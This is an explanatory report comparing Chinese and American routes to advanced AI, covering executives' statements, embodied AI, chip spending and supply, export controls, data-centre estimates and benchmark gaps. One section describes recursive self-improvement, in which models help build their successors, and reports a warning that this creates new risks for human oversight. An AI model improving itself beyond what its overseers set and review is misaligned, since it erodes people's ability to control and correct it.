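Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. That July in Shanghai he said that a foundation model, whether open or closed, was worthless without applications. He used to defend keeping models closed, but Baidu released the parameters of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. It then kept the much larger ERNIE 5.0 closed. Training a model that large shows that Baidu wants to compete near the frontier, but not that Li has changed his mind about AGI, since Baidu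 could want to compete for the sake of its search engine and cloud business.

### The odds, according to Chinese researchers

Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted the January summit, AGI-Next, on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked the panel how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He also called the question dangerous, because speakers at such an event aren't supposed to be negative about everything. His low estimate therefore deserves more weight than a high one would have.

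Yao called the probability "quite high" but gave no figure. He pointed out that China had repeatedly copied discoveries quickly and then improved on them, as it did with electric cars. But he said China would need a breakthrough in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, and its companies would need more people willing to take risks and business customers willing to pay for the best software. He also said that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable, and are much less comfortable with continual learning, which nobody yet knows how to achieve.

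Earlier in the discussion, when the moderator asked which company was most likely to discover the next major approach to AI, Yao chose OpenAI. Both answers could be right if a Chinese company became the leader by perfecting a method that OpenAI invented. That would be harder if the method led quickly to AGI, because there might be little time to copy it.

Tang gave no probability either. He said in his talk that China's gap with America "might still be widening", because outsiders mainly see what Chinese companies release openly, while most American models are closed. Zhipu benefits from enthusiasm about open Chinese models, so this admission also went against his interests. But he saw some hope in younger researchers who take more risks and in universities that finally have their own chips. He suggested that the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for research.

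The panel was discussing commercial leadership, and its members didn't all mean the same thing by AGI. Lin said that what people now call AGI is about solving rare problems, those where a user has searched everywhere and found nobody who can help. A very good assistant might do that without being able to replace most workers. Tang talked more ambitiously about machines that might eventually become conscious.

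### From seeing to acting: the embodied route

Many Chinese scientists think that AI will need to learn from the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described the process as a loop, and Qian shows that researchers elsewhere have proposed the same parts:

1. The model perceives its surroundings through images, sound and other signals as well as text.
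2. A world model predicts how those surroundings will change if the machine acts. A language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts the next state of the world.
3. A robot carries out the action.
4. The result goes back into training, so that the model makes a better prediction or choice next time.

Lin said he would like Qwen to be able to pour tea. Suppose a robot sees a pot and a cup, and predicts that tilting the pot by thirty degrees will fill the cup. If the tea spills when it tries this, the error shows that the model misjudged the weight of the pot or the speed of the tea, and training adjusts the model to correct it. Few people have written down exactly how a half-full teapot behaves, so a model trained only on text would have trouble learning this.

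Scientists in China disagree about how much of intelligence depends on interacting with the physical world. Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, expects AI to interact first with people through language models, then with a virtual world through agents, and finally with the physical world through robots. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction last. Zhu Song-chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants machines to develop values by living among people. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks robots are crucial for understanding the physical world but expects large models to remain the foundation.

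Some companies are building parts of the loop. Alibaba has made RynnBrain, a model for controlling robots, and its affiliate Ant Group has released a similar model that it described as a step towards AGI. Local governments have paid for training camps in which hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, but people operate some of these robots remotely, so the robots still rely on human teachers. Qian says that Wu's full loop does not exist yet.

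In recursive self-improvement through coding, an AI system writes the software and runs the experiments that produce its successor, which is better at both. This all happens in data centres, so a company with enough chips can run thousands of attempts at once, without the many robots it would need to practise a physical task like pouring tea at that scale. American laboratories therefore think coding could lead to very rapid progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set 2028 as the target for fully automated AI that builds its next generation. Qian expects China's self-improvement loop to close far more slowly.

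A single company can pursue both routes. American Affairs says the chief executives of Zhipu and Moonshot want to reach AGI by scaling language models, but Zhipu's chief executive also described the embodied loop. Tang's talk at the summit suggests that Zhipu could spend the next few years on software and still see robots as part of the route to AGI. He wants models to combine sight, sound and touch so that they can complete long tasks on phones and computers, then do a whole job, and only then enter the physical world.

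### AI that helps to build AI

Chinese laboratories were working on automated AI research before most of them called it that. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records straight back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop". It also said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures (the basic designs of AI models) in two days. Designs that work in small experiments often fail to improve large models, so the number alone is weak evidence of progress towards AGI.

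In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian thinks that by most technical readings MiniMax and the institute were both attempting recursive self-improvement, though neither used the term. MiniMax's figure is weaker evidence than the institute's research, because code for a consumer app counts towards the 80% and an engineer may still decide what all the code should do. At the summit, Yao Shunyu said Claude had already written 95% of the code for its own project. He considered this a form of self-learning, but expected the change to be gradual.

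Qian doesn't think the laboratories were hiding anything. Automated coding saves a company money whatever it believes about AGI, so MiniMax didn't need to mention a broader theory.

That silence ended in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of the MiMo model at the phone maker Xiaomi, told policymakers and investors at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that leading Chinese companies were beginning to discuss the subject openly by June. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

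Zhipu has gone furthest in public. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that the company's September fundraising announcement described a loop of "recursive self-improvement", in which each GLM model would train in environments built by the previous one. The models would generate and check much of their own training data, turn real tasks into practice exercises, and improve the software that trains and runs them. 凤凰网 reported that 60% of the new money would go towards this. But Yicai Global's account of the filing says the 60% also covers ordinary model training, computers and the systems that serve customers, so outsiders can't tell how much is for self-improvement.

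A few days later Tang announced, as a first result, that Zhipu had moved its GLM-5.3-Flash model onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors in two weeks and more than tripled the system's throughput. Yicai reported that an agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work. 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) adds that the cost of producing each piece of text was close to that on mainstream Nvidia hardware.

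The agent's main difficulty was finding out why a change had made things worse. A test of the whole system took hours and might show only that output had fallen by 20%. Zhipu's engineers built quick checks for small parts of the system, which showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, or which of two options ran faster under particular conditions. The agent used these checks to trace one fault through code in two programming languages, and to cut the time lost on one kind of data transfer from more than 30% to less than 1%.

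Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" now existed. Even that may be an overstatement, because GLM-5.3 improved the software that runs a related model, and faster software doesn't make a model more intelligent. The work also started from that model's first run on unfamiliar hardware with missing software, where large gains are easiest to find. People still set the goals, designed the checks and reviewed every risky change. The more important claim is that tasks with automatic checks can become training material for the next model. If GLM's successor learns to do this work better because GLM did it first, the loop will be improving the models themselves as well as the software that runs them.

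Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. By then, Zhipu's position was very close to the American laboratories' position.

Tencent has been more restrained. When Tencent (2026) released its Hy4 model that month, it advertised the model's rank among the world's leading open models. In a public question-and-answer session, the team said its next model would be much larger and it was investing heavily in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* also reports that the team hopes to reach the frontier by getting the most out of its resources. This is evidence that Tencent is trying to build a frontier model, but not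 that it plans to have AI build its own successor.

### Do they believe in robots, or do they lack chips?

China's shortage of advanced chips is a serious problem if coding is the main route to AGI. If the main route is robots, its factories become an advantage and a slower timetable gives its chipmakers time to catch up. Chinese companies therefore have a strong incentive to believe in the robot route. Qian thinks this incentive has developed alongside genuine conviction and the government's interest in practical uses.

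Some of the conviction clearly predates the chip shortage. Zhang Bo pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s, and Zhu's institute opened in 2020, two years before the United States introduced its broad restrictions on advanced AI chips. Google DeepMind also builds world models, even though it has plenty of chips. So scientists can have good reasons to believe the theory that have nothing to do with export controls.

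Incentives probably matter more to companies than theories of intelligence do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes provinces investing in local companies whose AI can learn from workers on factory floors, and sees robots as a possible answer to China's weak economy and ageing population. A start-up with no theory of intelligence could take up embodied AI because its province will pay for it. Embodied AI isn't an easy way to save chips, because learning from video takes a great deal of computing power.

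What companies do when they get more chips can help show whether their earlier priorities came from belief or necessity. Zhipu, which has a very large cluster of Chinese processors, has promoted software that improves itself, while robots remain the last stage of its plan. This suggests that its resources limited its interest in coding more than its beliefs did, though it is only one company. Yao Shunyu supports several routes for a different reason. He told a Tencent conference in June that it would be bleak if everyone copied the same path from language models to coding agents, and that robots and multimodal AI were only getting started, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. He was also answering a question about whether Tencent was late, and a company that is behind benefits if the race is long and has many routes.

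American beliefs about AGI deserve the same suspicion. Qian points out that the United States has abundant chips and less manufacturing than China, so its laboratories also favour a theory of AGI that suits the resources they already have.

### Making AGI useful to the state

Researchers, like companies, describe their work on AGI in terms the government favours. The Shanghai Innovation Institute presented its self-evolving system as a contribution to the AI+ adoption targets. Academics at leading universities have published reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing, public data and scientific research. Zhang Bo closed the January summit with language similar to that of State Council documents, telling entrepreneurs to treat AI as a general-purpose technology like water or electricity and make it widely available.

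This need not be dishonest, since a system that automates research might also help a factory, and officials who fund it for that reason may get the result they wanted. But the same project can then appear as adoption in a ministry's report and as AGI research in a laboratory's, so adding the two kinds of report together would count it twice.

Qian's evidence that scientists' ideas also reach the Five-Year Plan is mixed. In 2025 Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, connected AGI with swarms of agents that produce collective intelligence, and the plan lists swarm intelligence. This match is weak because the State Council had already used the same Chinese term in its 2017 AI plan, so Zhang may have borrowed it. Zhou Bowen's 2024 proposal to combine generalist and specialist AI is a closer match, since the plan promotes general-purpose and industry-specific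 models together. But Zhou runs a state-backed laboratory, so he had good reason to propose something officials were likely to want.

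## What do spending and chip use show about China's priorities?

Spending and chip use are better evidence of priorities than plans or speeches, but they are hard to interpret in China's case. A company with small data centres may be unable to get advanced chips, or it may not want them.

### What the companies spend

Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). That is about $20 billion at the exchange rate in Alibaba's results. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion for the year, or roughly $160 billion a quarter, so on average each American company was spending about four times as much as each Chinese one. The gap is probably wider in a normal quarter, because prepayments made Tencent's payments abnormally high in the second and third quarters,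 according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). However, the comparison leaves out ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, which does not publish comparable accounts.

In early 2025 Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate pointed out that this was only $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon had spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba invested more than 118 billion yuan in the six months to September 2026. That is about twice the planned pace. But average spending by the big American companies has also more than doubled since 2024, so Alibaba hasn't gained on them.

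Some of the extra spending did not add computing power. Alibaba attributed part of the increase to higher component prices and the timing of its purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), a quoted mainland price for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips had roughly tripled in a year.

The spending also strains Alibaba's finances. TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) covers the quarter to June. In the following quarter, Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in, and in August it sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. A company with only a mild interest in AI would be unlikely to do this.

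But Alibaba may be more interested in AI customers than in AGI. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that spending on AI computing should pay for itself within three years, and demand is growing among carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms. The 10.5 billion yuan that the company's AI laboratory and applications business lost in the third quarter is better evidence of an ambition to build AGI, though part of that loss came from running the Qwen app for more users. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI businesses and could later be used to train new generations of models.

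The American totals also overstate spending on AGI. Much of the $650 billion will pay for advertising systems, office software and services for cloud customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, found that the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute.

### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they reached the figure:

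1. They looked for cooling equipment in satellite images. One of the site's three zones had too little for powerful AI chips, so they left it out. Four buildings remained.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and therefore how much computing equipment they could run. The answer was 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured ghosts in the images where fans were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.
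4. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds that the estimate allows for about a quarter of the racks being empty. This gave roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. They converted the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard unit for comparing chips. A 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100, and the whole site came to 81,000 H100s.

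The American data center Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as China's Horinger site. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main computing hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Even with all of them, the Horinger site would have had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s, or around 60% of Colossus 2. The chip shortage therefore explains much of the gap between the two sites. But Horinger holds only about 11% of those chips. A government determined to build one giant training cluster could have made it several times larger, so some of the gap must be due to choice.

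Buildings and electricity are less of a problem for China than chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has over 40% of the American total, but according to estimates cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), it had only about a fifth as much AI computing power. Some of those data centres do ordinary work such as storing files, but the difference still suggests that China has room for more AI chips than it has.

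Chinese companies also use a lot of computing power that a survey of Huawei sites would miss. They rent the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign clouds, or twelve times Horinger's computing power, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Smuggling adds more. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. The figures differ because many servers travel through other countries. Some are ordinary servers, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

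### Beijing and Nvidia's chips

Both the American and Chinese governments are keeping Nvidia's chips out of China. Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips there in the quarter to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The H20 is a weaker model made to satisfy American export rules, but Washington had restricted it that April, so the lack of sales doesn't show what Beijing wanted. China's own resistance became clearer at the end of July, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip.

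The H200 is a better test because it is much more powerful and Washington has licensed some sales. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of the chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), and the total might be under 200,000. Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reported that this would be less than half of what the companies had asked for.

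By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Moon (2026), *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong, the obvious place to put them, didn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

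In November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. That figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese officials' public statements are less informative. In Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised American restrictions and said she was unaware of a Chinese university's reported purchase of H200s.

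An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same peak speed, so the chips in Hong Kong had more than seven times Horinger's computing capacity and about half of Colossus 2's. CFR, an American foreign-policy research organisation that wants to keep the export controls, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028.

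Beijing seems to have put self-reliance ahead of faster training in its decisions about Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. Analysts who spoke to Feng for *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the July purchases were meant to ease a shortage of training chips temporarily while China stayed focused on self-sufficiency. So officials do care about training large models, but apparently not enough to accept long-term dependence.

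The usual economic reason for blocking imports, that they take customers from domestic producers, is weaker in the case of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei couldn't meet demand even at home, so companies could have bought every chip Huawei made and the H200s as well. Beijing may have worried about later demand for Huawei's chips, because engineers with plenty of Nvidia chips have little reason to adapt their software to Huawei's.

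Forgoing foreign chips is fairly strong evidence that China's leaders don't expect AGI within a couple of years. If they did, and thought it would decide who led the world, they would probably take the chips now and deal with dependence later. It is much weaker evidence that they don't want AGI. Leaders who expected it in 2040 could sensibly give up two years of faster training to get a chip supply that no foreign government could cut off.

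### Priority is different from effort

Comparing only the number of chips that laboratories use for frontier research can put their priorities in the wrong order. Suppose one laboratory gives 80% of its 20,000 chips to this research, and another gives 30% of its 400,000. The first gives the research higher priority but uses 16,000 chips for it, while the second uses 120,000. This is a real risk when comparing DeepSeek with an American rival, because the first laboratory is about the size that DeepSeek's founder reportedly gave for his company.

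The percentage of its chips that a company uses for research can also be a misleading measure of its priorities. Suppose a company needs 15,000 chips to serve its existing customers. If it has 20,000 chips, it has 5,000 left for research, or 25%. If it has 100,000, it has 85,000 left, or 85%, even though its managers' priorities haven't changed. Lin Junyang complained that his side used most of its computing power to meet delivery requirements, which could describe a company that would use more chips for research or one that would use them to serve more customers.

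The most useful figure would be the share of *additional* chips that goes to research. In this example it is 100%, which can't be worked out from the total or the original percentage. Companies rarely publish this figure, but outsiders can get some idea of it when supply changes suddenly.

One such change took effect on 19 November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the American export control agency, said it aimed to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia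 and Singapore.

That same day Wu told investors that changes in computing policy around the world might force Alibaba to lower its long-term targets for capacity and investment. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% the next year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. Sean (2026) reported in *Alibaba Cloud* that the company's plan for 20 gigawatts of capacity might shrink until its own chips were ready. Wu's opinion of AI presumably hadn't changed that week, so this is good evidence that supply limits what Alibaba spends. However, he has an incentive to blame foreign rules for disappointing growth, and he was mainly talking about cloud computing for customers.

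### Why are the chips so scattered?

ChinaTalk's sceptic thinks China's main constraint is a lack of belief in AGI. He cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. But their owners spread them across many small clusters and left a lot of them underused. He argues that if investors had thought AGI was close, someone would have combined the chips into large clusters.

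Export controls are one explanation for idle chips, because they left Chinese buyers with whatever chips they could get. In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of a calculation and then exchange results before starting the next step. If nine in ten chips finish a step in one second and the rest take two, the whole cluster takes two seconds unless engineers can divide the work unevenly. A million chips of different makes and ages are therefore much less useful for training than a million identical ones. Epoch AI also describes the software tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, so an owner might leave a chip idle because it was too hard to use.

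Local politics is another explanation, since mayors wanted data centres of their own and some ended up with idle machines. But the claim that Chinese data centres stand empty may be outdated or never have been right. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 facilities and call it a lazy assumption. They also note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Huawei's unfilled orders also suggest that customers wanted its chips, at least by late 2026.

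Some companies have used large numbers of Chinese chips together. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Zhipu runs one of its models on more than 100,000. These systems are larger than any the sceptic could cite in early 2025, and they suggest that mismatched hardware was at least part of the problem.

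Local politics explains why companies haven't gathered China's scattered chips into one giant cluster better than it explains why the state hasn't. A start-up can't force a mayor in another province to hand over processors, but China's leaders could probably force many mayors to do so, as they forced Manus to give up its sale to Meta. If they have let the chips stay scattered, a single giant cluster probably matters less to them than local growth. The scattered chips are therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Zhipu wants, and somewhat better evidence of what Beijing wants.

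### Telling a shortage from a lack of interest

Changes in supply and price could help outsiders tell the two explanations apart:

| What happens | Likely response if frontier AI is a high priority | Likely response if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| More chips arrive | Companies start larger training runs | Most of the new chips serve customers |
| Chips become scarcer | Companies protect research and limit their services | Companies cut research first |
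| Officials ration imports | Most go to one or two laboratories with large training plans | Officials spread them widely or hold them back |
| Chips become cheaper | Companies keep spending and buy more | Companies cut their budgets |

These tests can't show whether China wants AGI or just a better chatbot, but they would show whether it has a strong ambition that export controls make hard to see.

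The first imports of H200s appear to have been spread among companies rather than concentrated, because ByteDance and Tencent got the same modest number. But 20,000 chips is a small sample, and the reasons the companies gave in their applications could be more informative if they ever became public.

A better test should come in 2027. Alibaba plans to begin mass production of its V900 chip in the first quarter, with three times the computing performance of its current one, according to CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), an account of Alibaba's and Tencent's earnings calls. Alibaba's managers said the company would then be able to train very large models entirely on its own chips, and that it was already using them to train the next Qwen model. Tencent said a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips could now handle most of the work of serving its cloud customers. That should let Tencent use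 its imported chips for training if it chooses.

The companies' plans for 2028 suggest limited ambition. Alibaba expects its capital spending to peak in 2027 and early 2028. Tencent says its spending has already peaked and will stay near that level through 2027. Both expect spending to fall after that, as Chinese chips become more plentiful. Lau expects much lower prices in 2028, so Tencent could spend less and still get more computing power. But a company that thought it was close to AGI and was held back only by a lack of chips would probably spend the savings on more of them. These are only forecasts, and both companies were speaking to investors who would like to see the spending end. If chips do become plentiful and budgets still fall, it will be much harder to blame export controls for the gap with American companies.

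## Which route has produced stronger AI so far, and why?

American companies have the strongest AI models, and in late 2026 their lead was growing. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind. It is harder to tell how much of the lead comes from letting private companies choose their own goals, because the US government has also kept the best chips from Chinese companies.

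### Scores in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an index from 0 to 100. When it introduced the current version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Kimi came first on one of the nine tests, which covers coding and other command-line tasks. On a test of scientific research work, it completed 34% of the tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

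By 8 December the gap had grown from 12 points to 18, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led, American companies held all top ten places, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. In about six weeks the best American score had risen by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

American companies also lead on a harder test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Two companies are therefore well ahead of all others, including American companies with plenty of money and chips.

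According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a gap of about six months for the next leading Chinese model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might reach nine months.

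### Why the estimates differ

In July 2026, it looked to many people as if China had closed the AI gap with the US. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. Stanford University's annual AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

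The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. On CAISI's scale of overall ability, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Suppose an American model is 400 points ahead of a Chinese one. On a hard task that the American model solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the Chinese model's odds are 1 to 10 and it succeeds about 9% of the time. On an easy task that the American model solves 99% of the time, the Chinese model succeeds about 91% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore appears as a gap of 41 percentage points on the hard task and eight on the easy one.

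CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in public software | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 21.4% | 40.7% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% |

On the first two tests alone, the models look almost equal. The last test is the only one of the five that CAISI keeps private. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes a model's score exaggerate how well it would do on unfamiliar work. This is probably one reason the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new overall score.

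Different ways of combining tests also produce different gaps. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 2.9 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but between 4.4 and 6.1 months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each test is from the scores themselves, using the formula

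expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and s measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because a good result on a hard test counts for more, Epoch AI's method is less easily fooled by tests that nearly every model passes.

These figures all measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. The gap is longer when measured by how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level. Using trends up to July, scaling01 expected them to take until March 2027 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. That 11-month gap is almost twice the backward-looking one because the American trend was steeper. It is more relevant to who reaches AGI first, although it is a forecast rather than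 a measurement.

Release dates are another source of error. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before anyone outside the company could, and companies may hold back stronger models for longer than that. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have fewer chips to train them on.

The overall gap seems to be six to nine months as of December 2026. It is smaller for web design and everyday coding, and larger for scientific research.

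### Cheaper, but not always

Chinese models became popular partly because they cost so little, but by late 2026 much of that advantage was gone. In July, Kimi K3 scored within three points of Anthropic's best public model and cost about a third as much per task ($0.94 against $2.75), according to Artificial Analysis. But three smaller American models already cost no more than Zhipu's GLM-5.2. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's newer GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08, according to Huxiu.

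A model with a lower price per token (the fragments of text that models read and write) can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. Suppose one model charges $2 per million tokens and needs 2.5 million to finish a job, for a total of $5. Another that charges $10 per million but needs only 100,000 finishes the job for $1. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 still reasoned less efficiently than American models, so a low price per token may not save customers money on long tasks.

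For simpler work, Chinese models are often still good value. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in cost, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The highest scores are expensive from any developer. Moving Claude Opus 5.5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest raised its index score from 35 to 58 and its cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04.

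China's clearest success is in open-weight models. The best of these have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report with the same figure. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than two weeks after introducing it. A company that runs the model on its own machines pays only for the hardware and electricity and doesn't have to send its data to anyone.

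Other developers have used this freedom widely. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found in 2025 that new Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads, about 17% of the total to 16%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company can download a model a thousand times while another serves a million people from one copy. American companies have begun to respond. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Amazon's open-weight Ergo took 177 days to match Anthropic's Fable 5, while Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match another closed American model.

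The market-led route has produced the strongest models, but Chinese companies have produced most of the strongest ones that anyone can download. Being behind may help explain why these companies release their models openly, since a company that can't sell the best model can still attract developers by giving away a good one.

### Money and chips

The American companies have had far more money. Stanford put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global, and counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. More money buys more chips, which let a laboratory train larger models and test more ideas before choosing one. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American laboratories as using plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese ones accept somewhat weaker models in exchange for efficiency.

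But Chinese companies can't buy the best chips however much money they raise. The United States has private control of AI and nearly unlimited access to advanced chips, while China has state direction and a chip shortage. If American models are better, either difference could be the reason. Separating the two would require a state-directed country that could buy all the chips it wanted, or a market-led one that couldn't, and no such country is competing at the frontier.

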